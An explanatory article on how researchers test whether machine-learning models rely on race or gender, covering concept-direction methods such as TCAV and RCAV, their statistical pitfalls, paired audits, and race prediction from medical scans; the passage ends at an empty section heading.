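# Testing Whether a Model Relies on Race or Gender: Internal Concept Tests and Paired Audits

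## What does it mean for a model to rely on race or gender?

Employers, banks and public agencies use machine-learning models to sort applications. Discrimination law in many countries forbids these organizations to base certain decisions on race, sex and some other characteristics, known as protected attributes. A model relies on a protected attribute when its decision would change if the attribute, or the model's information about it, changed and all else stayed the same. Researchers test for reliance with internal concept tests, in which they look for the attribute in the numbers the model computes on the way to a decision, and with paired audits, in which they submit pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race or gender and compare the model's decisions.

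Take a company that gives a language model an advertisement for an IT post, pastes in a résumé, and asks whether to hire the candidate, Yes or No. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a task of this kind, with 111 résumés whose names they had altered to signal race and gender. Suppose the applicant is Lakisha Brown, whose first name suggests to most American readers that she is a Black woman, and the model answers No. Someone who suspects that race had something to do with it might be making any of four claims:

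1. *Encoding*: from the model's internal numbers, an observer can predict applicants' race better than by chance.
2. *Internal effect*: the decision changes when someone alters the model's internal information about race.
3. *Swap effect*: the decision changes when the résumé signals a different race, say because "Lakisha" has become "Emily", and the rest of the page stays as it was.
4. *Group gap*: across all applicants, the model says Yes to Black and white candidates at different rates.

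Unlike encoding and the group gap, the internal effect and the swap effect are forms of reliance. People often cite encoding and the group gap as evidence of reliance. These two are also facts about a population of applicants, so neither can be true of a single applicant such as Lakisha.

### From résumé to answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, called its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the activations at layer *l*, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the function that layer computes, and layer zero is the input. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model that *It's How You Ask* (Van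 Koevering and Field, 2026) examined for traces of gender, has 28 layers, each with 3,072 activations per token.

At the end, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Only two of these matter for the hiring question, and Fuentes and Mueller use the difference between them, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If Lakisha's résumé yields 1.2 for Yes and 2.0 for No, the difference is −0.8. Counting only those two answers, the probability of a Yes is about 31%, and a model that always gives its higher-scoring answer prints No. It would also print No if the difference were −8, so the printed answer doesn't show how close the decision was.

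One can treat a list of 3,072 activations as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. One way to find the arrow for a concept is to average the activations over examples that have the concept and subtract the average over examples that lack it. For example, in a layer with only two activations, if résumés that signal a Black applicant average (4, 5) and résumés that signal a white applicant average (2, 5), the difference is (2, 0). The concept direction runs along the first axis because the second activation is the same on average for both groups. Fuentes and Mueller built a direction for expertise this way, using sentences by self-described experts and novices.

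The idea that models store concepts as directions is a hypothesis called linear representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses. So a tester who finds no direction for race has not shown that the model holds no information about race, because the model may store that information in another form.

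### Race without a "race" field

Lakisha doesn't state her race on her résumé, and the company could delete her name as well. Deleting it would help less than one might expect, because other parts of an application also correlate with race and gender.

A proxy variable is an input that correlates with the protected attribute but is not the attribute itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the standard example. A bank trains a system on twenty years of loan data that doesn't include skin colour, and the system associates living in one postcode with defaulting. If that postcode correlates with a racial origin, refusing loans to its residents harms people of that origin.

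Often several inputs act as proxies for the same protected attribute, so deleting the attribute does not remove the information. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, call this redundant encoding. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured it in 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.85. Its score fell to 0.78 when they removed names, e-mail addresses and links, and to 0.75 when they also removed words such as "salesman" and "waitress". Removing hobbies made no further difference. A neural language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. Its score fell to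 0.54 only after they deleted the 40,000 most predictive terms, and a screening model working from the same résumés began to lose accuracy well before that point. More gender information may remain than these scores suggest, since Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the classifier on the shortened texts, and a newly trained one might have found cues that the old one had not needed.

The evidence for ethnicity comes mostly from constructed résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to nameless Singaporean résumés and asked language models to guess the candidate's background. The models did so almost perfectly, and Tan and colleagues concluded that languages were enough to identify it. But they always removed languages last, so they never tested the other cues alone. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026)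 did so with Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a few lines about community work and interests. The models still named the intended background about 76% of the time. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

These results don't give rates for ordinary applications, because the researchers in both studies chose the cues because of their associations. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used German résumés written by language models and found that, after anonymisation, gender was easy to recover but ethnicity was hard to recover.

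It is also hard to find "race" inside a model because the model may compute different things from explicit racial labels than from indirect cues such as language and country. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared the two and found that they overlapped only in part. In its data, Russian was the most common language among white patients, and the internal signal for "white" that came from indirect cues was associated with Russia and Eastern Europe.

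### Why the four claims come apart

Encoding is the easiest of the four to establish. Lakisha's name is in the text, so we would expect the activations to carry some trace of it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a probe (a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations) recovered users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internals with at least 94% accuracy. A classifier that used only the surface wording of the conversations, with no language model, did almost as well. High probe accuracy may therefore reflect the input more than the model's processing of it.

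A model can also encode information that it doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This result concerns tense rather than race, and it doesn't prove that the models' outputs ignored tense, but it does show that encoding information isn't enough to establish that a model uses it.

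An internal effect says more, and can still leave every actual decision where it was. Go back to Lakisha's logit difference of −0.8. Suppose a tester pushes the activations one full step along the race direction, the difference rises by 1.0, and the answer flips to Yes. That is an internal effect. Now suppose that replacing "Lakisha" with "Emily" moves the activations only a tenth as far. The difference becomes −0.7 and the answer is still No. Only applicants within 0.1 of the line would notice the swap. The tester has shown what happens under a push that no résumé in the pile may ever deliver. Joshi and colleagues draw the limit in similar terms: an intervention supports a claim about how the output changes under the conditions tested, and does not show that the tester has found *the* mechanism. (An internal effect does bring encoding with it, since the tester built the direction from examples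 that it separates.)

The swap effect concerns the decision itself, so it looks closest to what most people mean by discrimination, but it doesn't always produce a gap between groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, stated race and gender outright in generated candidate profiles. They found that chat-style models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, an advantage equivalent to about eight months of extra education. If such a model screened a pool in which Black applicants averaged about eight months less education, the hiring rates could come out roughly equal even though the model would be relying on race in every close case.

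A model can also show a swap effect without an internal effect along the direction that a tester has found. The model may be responding to something else the name suggests, such as social class, or the tester may have the wrong direction.

A model can produce a gap between groups without relying on race or gender. Suppose the company also hires for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence, which 60% of the men who apply and 30% of the women hold, and the model says Yes to exactly those who hold one. Changing an applicant's name from "Greg" to "Emily" doesn't change the model's answer, but men still get offers at twice the rate women do. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that when the true rates in two groups are π₀ and π₁, any model that says Yes equally often to both must have error rates that sum to at least |π₀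 − π₁|. In this example, that minimum is 30 percentage points. Examining the model's internals cannot settle whether the employer should require the licence.

The forklift model encodes gender even though it does not use gender to make decisions. If half the applicants are men, an observer who guesses "man" for every Yes and "woman" for every No will be right 65% of the time, so the activations that produced the answers must contain at least that much information about gender. This follows from another result in Parikh and colleagues, that if the internal representation were statistically independent of the group, the decisions would be too. A careless tester could even find an internal effect, because a "gender direction" built from these applicants would be partly a forklift-licence direction, and pushing the activations along it would change the model's decisions.

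### Two families of test, and the access they need

A concept test finds a concept direction and measures whether the output responds to it. The tester records the activations that a set of examples produces at some layer, uses them to find the direction, and then moves the activations along it or removes their component along it. A well-known version computes a TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score, the share of inputs in a class whose score for that class rises when the activations move slightly along the direction. Concept tests address encoding and the internal effect.

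Internal concept tests require the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box access. It also describes an arrangement that lets an outside auditor run any computation on the model but not copy it, which would be enough for a concept test. *Access Denied* (2025) describes a grey area between white-box access and none, in which auditors see some of the model's inner workings. An auditor who receives activations but cannot change them can test only for encoding.

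A paired audit tests for the swap effect by submitting matched cases that differ only in a signal of the attribute and comparing the decisions. Such audits are older than language models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) connects them with an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who compared employers' responses to identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names. Audits of language models can also use signals other than names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used names, dialect, earlier conversations and plain labels such as "Black male". *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) put several cues into the same résumé.

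All of this requires only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so a journalist or a rejected applicant could in principle do it. But as Casper and colleagues point out, the result depends on which inputs the auditor thought to try. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing its faults elsewhere.

Neither family of tests measures the group gap. That requires the employer's records on a real pool of applicants, including each applicant's race or gender and the decision made. Wang and colleagues note that current rules such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, focus on these aggregate gaps. Such an audit would find a large gap in the forklift model's decisions, although changing an applicant's name would not alter any of them.

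## How does a concept test measure sensitivity to race or gender?

Most concept tests build on TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They designed it for image classifiers, and their standard example tests whether stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra". A tester can use the same procedure to check whether the concept "woman" matters when a hiring model answers "Yes".

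### The procedure

The tester starts with one set of examples that have the concept, such as photographs of striped things or résumés of women, and another set that lack it. Kim and colleagues used random photographs for the second set. The tester doesn't have to retrain the model or define the concept in words. A few dozen examples can be enough, and for one test Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

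A direction for "woman" captures whatever its examples have in common. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a race direction built from sentences in African American and mainstream white English, so that direction primarily captures dialect. It also describes a gender direction built from sentences that ChatGPT wrote about gender stereotypes.

Next, the tester trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The concept direction *v* is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the examples that have the concept. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the tester has no usable direction and should stop.

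Then comes the model's response. Write f(x) for the activations that input x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the model, from that layer up to the logit of the class under test. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The sensitivity is the change in the logit when the activations move a tiny distance along *v*, divided by that distance. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the gradient is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

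Finally, the tester repeats this for every input in the class and counts:

TCAV score = (inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

If the class holds 100 résumés and S is positive for 80 of them, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept raises the logit for almost every résumé, a score near 0 means it lowers the logit for almost every résumé, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

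Any two sets of examples will give some boundary, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) for multiple tests. In a variant called relative TCAV, the tester replaces the random set with examples of a contrasting concept. This suits gender better, since a random set of résumés also contains women.

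### Aprons, ping-pong balls and captions

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on GoogleNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers then widely used. Many of the results were expected, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The "female" concept was also highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", in line with what other researchers had noticed by looking at examples. Neither network had gender or race among its class labels.

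Kim and colleagues checked the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions. Then they removed the captions and measured accuracy, which should fall only if a network had been relying on them. The concept scores agreed with the accuracy results. For cabs, all the networks used the picture, and the picture concept scored high. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did accuracy without captions. By comparison, 50 people who looked at saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that matter to the output) for two of the networks picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

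The findings about race and gender had no such ground truth, because a researcher can remove a caption from a photograph but can't remove "female" from a picture of someone in an apron without changing anything else. The apron result may well be right, since the network could easily have learned what an apron is from photographs that mostly showed women, but the only evidence for it is the test score and the plausibility of the result.

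In the same work, Kim and colleagues built a direction for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the CEO direction was partly a direction for suits. A "female" direction could likewise be partly a direction for kitchens, which is a reason for some caution in interpreting the test.

### A model with two activations

A toy model shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, a₁, represents the applicant's qualifications, and the second, a₂, represents gender, with 0 for men and 2 for women. The logit for Yes equals a₁, so the model encodes gender perfectly but does not use it. The gradient of the logit with respect to the activations is (1, 0) for every applicant.

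Suppose that the women in the example set happen to be junior. They average (3.5, 2), while the men average (5, 0). The difference is (−1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so the direction scaled to length one is (−0.6, 0.8). (A linear classifier would find the same direction if the examples clustered tightly around these averages.) The derivative is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6 for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 0. If the tester draws new examples from the same pool, the women will be junior again and the score will again be 0. The result therefore passes the significance test, and the tester concludes that the model marks women down, when it actually marks junior people down.

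With balanced examples, in which men and women both average 5 on qualifications, the direction is (0, 1) and the derivative is correctly 0. But the formula counts only derivatives above zero, so a derivative of exactly zero gives a score of 0, which normally means a strong negative effect. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw.

In practice the averages never match exactly. In one run, the sampled women are slightly better qualified, so the derivative is 0.02, every applicant counts as positive, and the score is 1. In the next, the derivative is −0.02, no applicant counts as positive, and the score is 0. The scores average about 0.5 only over many runs.

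Next, let the model really penalise women:

logit = a₁ − max(0, a₂ − 1)

Men lose nothing, because their a₂ is 0. Women lose 1 point, which is more than the 0.8 that separated Lakisha Brown from a Yes. Suppose the test still uses the clean direction (0, 1). For a man, the derivative is 0, because the penalty starts only above 1 and a tiny increase in a₂ doesn't change his logit. But changing his a₂ from 0 to 2 lowers his logit by 1. The derivative doesn't show this drop because it reflects only the effect of tiny changes.

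The derivative is −1 for women, so a tester who looked at women's résumés would find the penalty. But TCAV takes its inputs from one class, and the obvious class here is the résumés that earn a Yes, which include few women because of the penalty. If 95 of 100 such résumés belong to men, the women's never count as positive, while noise in the direction makes all of the men's count as positive in half of the runs and none in the other half. The average score is then 0.475, which is not significantly different from 0.5 in a t-test on 500 runs. A harsher penalty would be harder to detect because it would leave even fewer women in the class.

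The score also ignores the size of the derivative. If the logit is a₁ + 0.0001a₂ and the direction is clean enough, the derivative is positive for everyone and the score is 1, the same as if the coefficient were 10. Yet changing an applicant's gender would move the logit by only 0.0002, which would matter for almost no applicants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only the sign counts and note that a different measure could take size into account.

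Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, use a similar measure for models that grade spoken English. They average 1 − cos θ over speakers, where θ is the angle between the concept direction and the gradient. A value of 1 means that the grade doesn't respond to the concept, a value below 1 means that the concept raises the grade, and a value above 1 means that the concept lowers it. The negligible effect above would get 0.9999, which is correctly close to 1. The junior women would get 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6, which is as wrong as before because the concept direction is still wrong.

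### Directions that carry a second concept

A problem like the one with the junior women also occurs in trained networks. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call it entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They studied it with computer-generated pictures of simple shapes so that they could control what a network had to learn. They trained one network on pictures in which colour, shape and texture combined freely, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Then they tested both networks for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour.

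In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. But that network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so it was probably not using colour. Its direction for red had shifted towards its direction for triangle, so the score for red measured sensitivity to triangles. The toy model's false result has the same form, with "woman" in place of "red" and "junior" in place of "triangle".

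Nicolson and colleagues also found that directions for mutually exclusive concepts tend to point away from each other. Their "red" direction, for example, also represented "not blue" and "not green". A direction for one racial group might likewise point partly away from the others, making it hard to tell which group the model was responding to.

Balancing the examples, as in the toy model, fixes this problem only for differences the tester has recorded. Résumés also differ in many ways that nobody has measured.

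*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) more specifically recommends taking all the examples, with and without the concept, from a single class. For a hiring model, the tester would compare women who got a Yes with men who got a Yes. This keeps the difference between Yes and No out of the direction. However, if past decisions favoured men, the women who got a Yes had to be better qualified than the men who did. Suppose the women average (6.5, 2) and the men (5, 0). The direction becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the derivative becomes +0.6. The score jumps from 0 to 1, so the toy model now appears to favour women even though it still ignores gender.

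The same study describes replacing the classifier's weights with a "pattern" direction, because noise in the activations can leave the weights misaligned with the concept. A pattern direction is the difference between averages, as the formula in Schnoor and colleagues shows. This is the same calculation that gave (−0.6, 0.8) from the junior women. Pattern directions may well be less noisy, but they do not correct for a lopsided set of examples.

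Labroo and colleagues tried to clean up the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each stands for one concept. The concepts became easier to recover, but the grade's measured sensitivity to them fell, especially in small layers. Without a ground truth, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoder removed contamination or discarded part of a real effect.

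Nicolson and colleagues propose computing the angles between the directions for related concepts and checking whether they match expectations. A tester could compare the direction for "woman" with those for "junior", "part-time" and "career break". If two directions nearly coincide, a score for one is also a score for the other. The check finds only overlaps with concepts the tester thought to include, and it doesn't remove the overlap or show how much of the score is due to each concept.

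### The wrong comparison group

A direction is named after the examples that have the concept, but it depends just as much on the examples that don't. Nicolson and colleagues saw this in a network they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted directions for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. When they used random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

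When Nicolson and colleagues compared the directions, the one for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two terms have opposite meanings. This was probably because they shared a contrast set, so both directions mostly represented "vascular structures present". The researchers concluded that neither choice of contrast gave interpretable medical scores.

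This case is worrying because the scores looked so good. Many were consistent from layer to layer, and irregular features scored high for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. A tester who looked only at these scores would have reported that the network relied on the same features a doctor would.

Someone testing for race could likewise contrast Black applicants' résumés with white applicants' résumés, everyone else's résumés, or random text from the internet. With random text, the direction may mostly represent whether a text is a résumé.

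### Which layer?

The tester also has to pick a layer, and the result can depend on the choice. Nicolson and colleagues prove that pushing the activations along a direction in one layer can match a push along some direction in a later layer, for every input, only if the function between the two layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first direction. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. So the "gender direction" in layer 10 differs from the "gender direction" in layer 20, even if the tester builds both from the same résumés.

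In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so poor concept directions don't explain the contradiction. Nicolson and colleagues then counted how many layers fell on each side of the neutral score. The layers rarely split evenly, doing so in 5.5% of cases with the artificial shapes and 2.1% with ordinary photographs. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

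They advise testing several layers, which exposes a contradiction but doesn't resolve it. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the chance of a malignant prediction at one layer and lower it at another. The classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they had no grounds for preferring either layer.

Kim and colleagues suggest that scores near the output reflect more direct influence, and they observed that the race signal for ping-pong balls grew stronger there. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives another possible explanation. Close to the output, the little that remains of the model is nearly linear. In a linear model, a given direction has the same effect on every input, so any single run scores all or nothing, as in the toy model. Scores can therefore grow more extreme towards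 the output without the model relying more heavily on race.

### False positives and a proposed repair

Kim and colleagues reported that their significance test filtered out spurious directions. Pfau and colleagues tested this on two pairs of concept and class that should be unrelated, colour with "apron" and texture with "great white shark". TCAV gave a significant result at every layer they tried, a false-positive rate of 100%.

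They trace the problem to the t-test, which underestimates how much scores vary when the directions are meaningless. The toy model shows one way repetition can mislead. Each run draws a new contrast set but reuses the same examples of the concept. Suppose the 50 women used as examples happen to be 0.1 less qualified than women in general, and the average of the contrast set varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then the women will look less qualified in about 84% of the runs, and the average score will be about 0.16. Over 500 runs, that result will look certain, even though every run uses the same 50 women.

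Pfau and colleagues propose a method called RCAV, which changes two things. Instead of a derivative, it uses a step of definite length α:

s(x) = h(f(x) + αv) − h(f(x))

Here *v* has length one, and h gives the probability of the class instead of its logit. In the toy model with the hidden penalty, a step of 2 raises a man's a₂ from 0 to 2, which reveals the lost point.

RCAV also replaces the t-test with a permutation test. The tester shuffles the labels "has the concept" and "lacks it" among the examples, builds a direction from the shuffled labels, and scores it. The tester repeats this hundreds of times and counts how often a direction built from shuffled labels scores as well as the one built from the true labels.

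Before the correction for multiple tests, RCAV's false-positive rate was 5% on the aprons and 13% on the sharks. After it, both rates were 0%. The new significance test, a permutation test, reduced false positives more than the definite step did. For the sharks, before correction, the permutation test alone lowered the rate from 100% to 60%, and the definite step alone lowered it to 93%. Nobody knows whether the network ignores colour when it labels an apron, but Pfau and colleagues chose these pairs because a connection seemed unlikely.

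Their better evidence comes from slides of lymph-node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous slides and trained a network on them, so that it could use contrast as a shortcut. Then they changed the contrast of each slide by 3% and recorded how far the network's output moved. RCAV ranked 92% of pairs of slides in the right order of sensitivity, while TCAV ranked 45% correctly, slightly worse than chance. With textures on pictures of clothes, RCAV ranked only 64% correctly and worked at just two layers. The network didn't seem to store those textures along a single direction.

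To check whether a concept test worked, Pfau and colleagues established the ground truth by changing the input and observing the output, as a paired audit does. They could do this because contrast, unlike gender, can be adjusted directly.

One problem with RCAV is that the tester has to choose the length of the step. In the toy model, a step of 1 shows no sensitivity because the penalty starts only beyond that point. A step of 10 lowers a man's score by nine points, but only by giving him an a₂ of 10, which no résumé could produce. Pfau and colleagues found that the choice made little difference on the lymph-node slides, though that is only one dataset and one concept.

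Shuffling also doesn't solve the problem with the junior women, because it breaks the examples' link with seniority as well as with gender. If the model responds to seniority, the real direction can outscore the shuffled ones, and the test can still falsely indicate sensitivity to gender.

In a fully linear model, the permutation test can't detect sensitivity to race or gender, even if the model explicitly subtracts a point from every woman's score. Every direction, real or shuffled, scores either 0% or 100%, so every shuffled direction scores as extremely as the real one.

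### Scores that won't settle down

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that collecting more random examples does not remove the noise from the TCAV score. With N random examples, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the variance of the score levels off. This happens because some inputs have a sensitivity close to zero, so even a slight change in the direction can flip them from positive to negative.

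In one experiment, they trained a small network on American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it for the concepts "male" and "female". At one layer, the curve they fitted to the variance flattened out at about 0.025, which is a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding more random examples would not reduce it further. Two auditors could run the same test on the same model and get scores of 0.4 and 0.6.

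Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several runs of modest size, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Reducing a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.016 therefore takes a hundred runs. Averaging reduces the noise from the contrast sets, but not any error that all the runs share.

Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the examples to find one good direction. They replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is zero. (This α sets the steepness of the curve and is unrelated to RCAV's step.) With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.02 and −0.02 count as 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 1 and 0, and a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as 0.5. With another choice of α, the result is the probability that the concept's true effect is positive.

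This is an improvement for neutral concepts. But with enough data, even a trivial effect can come out as almost certainly positive, so a high probability doesn't mean a large effect. The junior women, at −0.6, still score almost exactly 0.

All of this assumes an honest tester, but a dishonest one could manipulate the scores. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed scores radically by slightly altering the example pictures.

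### Recent tests for gender, race and language

Labroo and colleagues' study of speaking tests comes closest to a careful use of the method on a demographic concept. They examined two models that grade English learners, one using only transcripts and the other using transcripts and audio. For each concept, they separately measured the model's encoding of it and the grade's sensitivity to it. They also tested concepts that *should* affect the grade, levels of proficiency, to check that the method could detect a real effect.

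The published average exam scores for each group help a reader judge how far to trust each direction. Women and men both averaged 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 6, so a gender direction is unlikely to be tracking proficiency instead. Dutch speakers averaged 0.82 points above everyone else, and Gujarati speakers 0.45 below. A "Dutch" direction therefore probably reflects some proficiency, and a grader that responds to it may just be responding to the proficiency it is meant to assess. Overall, how easily a concept could be recovered was a poor predictor of its influence on the grade, and both depended on the model.

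In an earlier study, Wei and co-workers deliberately built a bias related to first language into an older kind of grader, and the method recovered it. The apron result was never checked against a known bias in this way. However, the study tested first language rather than gender, and the grader used hand-made features rather than a modern neural network.

*Beyond Genre* (Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur, 2025) tested whether a singer's gender or language affected how four music models represented genres. These models turn recordings into lists of numbers for use in search and recommendation. The study balanced its examples within each genre, trained 500 classifiers per concept, and reported what it calls TCAV scores. In the model MERT, the scores for "female vocals" were well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop.

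The models have no output to differentiate, so Gebhardt and colleagues could not compute sensitivities. Each score is instead the share of a genre's tracks that fell on the "female" side of the classifier's boundary. Half of the test tracks in each genre had female singers, so a perfect classifier would score exactly 0.5 for every genre. A score below 0.5, such as metal's, means that the classifier mistook more women for men than men for women. These scores describe what the models encode and don't measure any decision.

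It also changes how to read their Portuguese results. The speech-recognition model Whisper scored close to 0.5 in most genres, which they took as a sign that it keeps language and genre apart. But their Portuguese classifier was almost perfect on Whisper, and an almost perfect classifier has to score close to 0.5.

To validate the test, Gebhardt and colleagues compared the pattern across genres with known imbalances in the music industry. They also adjusted a hip-hop direction towards "female vocals", and the share of men among the top-ranked hip-hop tracks fell steadily. When they listened to the tracks that still ranked high and were labelled as by men, they found that many featured women. The "female vocals" direction therefore seems to track vocal gender, though they accept that it may also reflect other characteristics they couldn't balance.

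BiasLens, from Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, applies concept directions to language models. To test whether a model links doctors with men, the tester has GPT-4o write 150 sentences about each of "doctor", "male" and "female", and builds a direction for each concept at every layer. The tester then pushes the model along the "doctor" directions while it reads a neutral prompt, and uses a sparse autoencoder to record how its final activations change. The same procedure for "male" and "female" gives three vectors of change, and the bias score is:

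| cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female) |

This score measures association inside the model. The formula doesn't include the model's output, so a high score isn't evidence that any decision would change. Because the formula takes an absolute value, you can't tell from the score alone which group the model associates more closely with doctors.

Gao and colleagues checked BiasLens against measures of behaviour, but mostly for concepts other than gender or race. They took six topics from restaurant and film reviews, such as food and service, and tested whether the model judged a review's tone differently when it mentioned a topic. For two Gemma models, the BiasLens ranking of the topics had a correlation of 0.94 with one such measure, which means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with four measures ran from −0.94 to 1.00,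 partly because the measures themselves gave conflicting results on that model.

For gender and occupation, the concept test's correlation with an established test of associations in sentence representations was 0.79 and 0.73 for the two Gemma models and 0.42 for Llama. The established test also measures the model's internal representations, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about the model's decisions. Correlations with a test based on the probabilities the model assigns to gendered sentences were weaker, from 0.15 to 0.49.

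Gao and colleagues tested race only when they looked for new forms of bias in medicine. In the smaller Gemma model, the score for "pain" was 0.117 between male and female and 0.0008 between white and Black. The highest race score, for "mental illness", was 0.032. They had no ground truth for the medical findings and supported them by citing sociological research with similar patterns. The very low score for race and pain might mean that the model doesn't associate the two, or equally that 150 generated sentences about "black" gave a poor direction for race.

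## If a model encodes race, does it use it?

A successful probe doesn't prove that a model discriminates. The clearest evidence for this comes from medical imaging, where neural networks can identify a patient's race from scans in which doctors can't see it. Researchers have since tested in several ways whether the networks' diagnoses depend on that information.

### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve). For Black patients, this is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and it stayed high on data from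 other hospitals.

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which features revealed race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks did about as well on patients with no recorded disease. They could still predict race after the researchers removed bone-density information, and one ninth of the image was usually enough. They did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

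The result is less clear for some kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks used ultrasound videos of the heart to predict age and sex accurately across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly to other institutions. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

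These networks learned to predict race because they were trained to. Gichoya and colleagues also probed a diagnostic network, which is trained only to find disease, and could predict race from its activations even where race and disease were only weakly correlated. They concluded that diagnostic models were at risk of using race.

### Probing a diagnostic network

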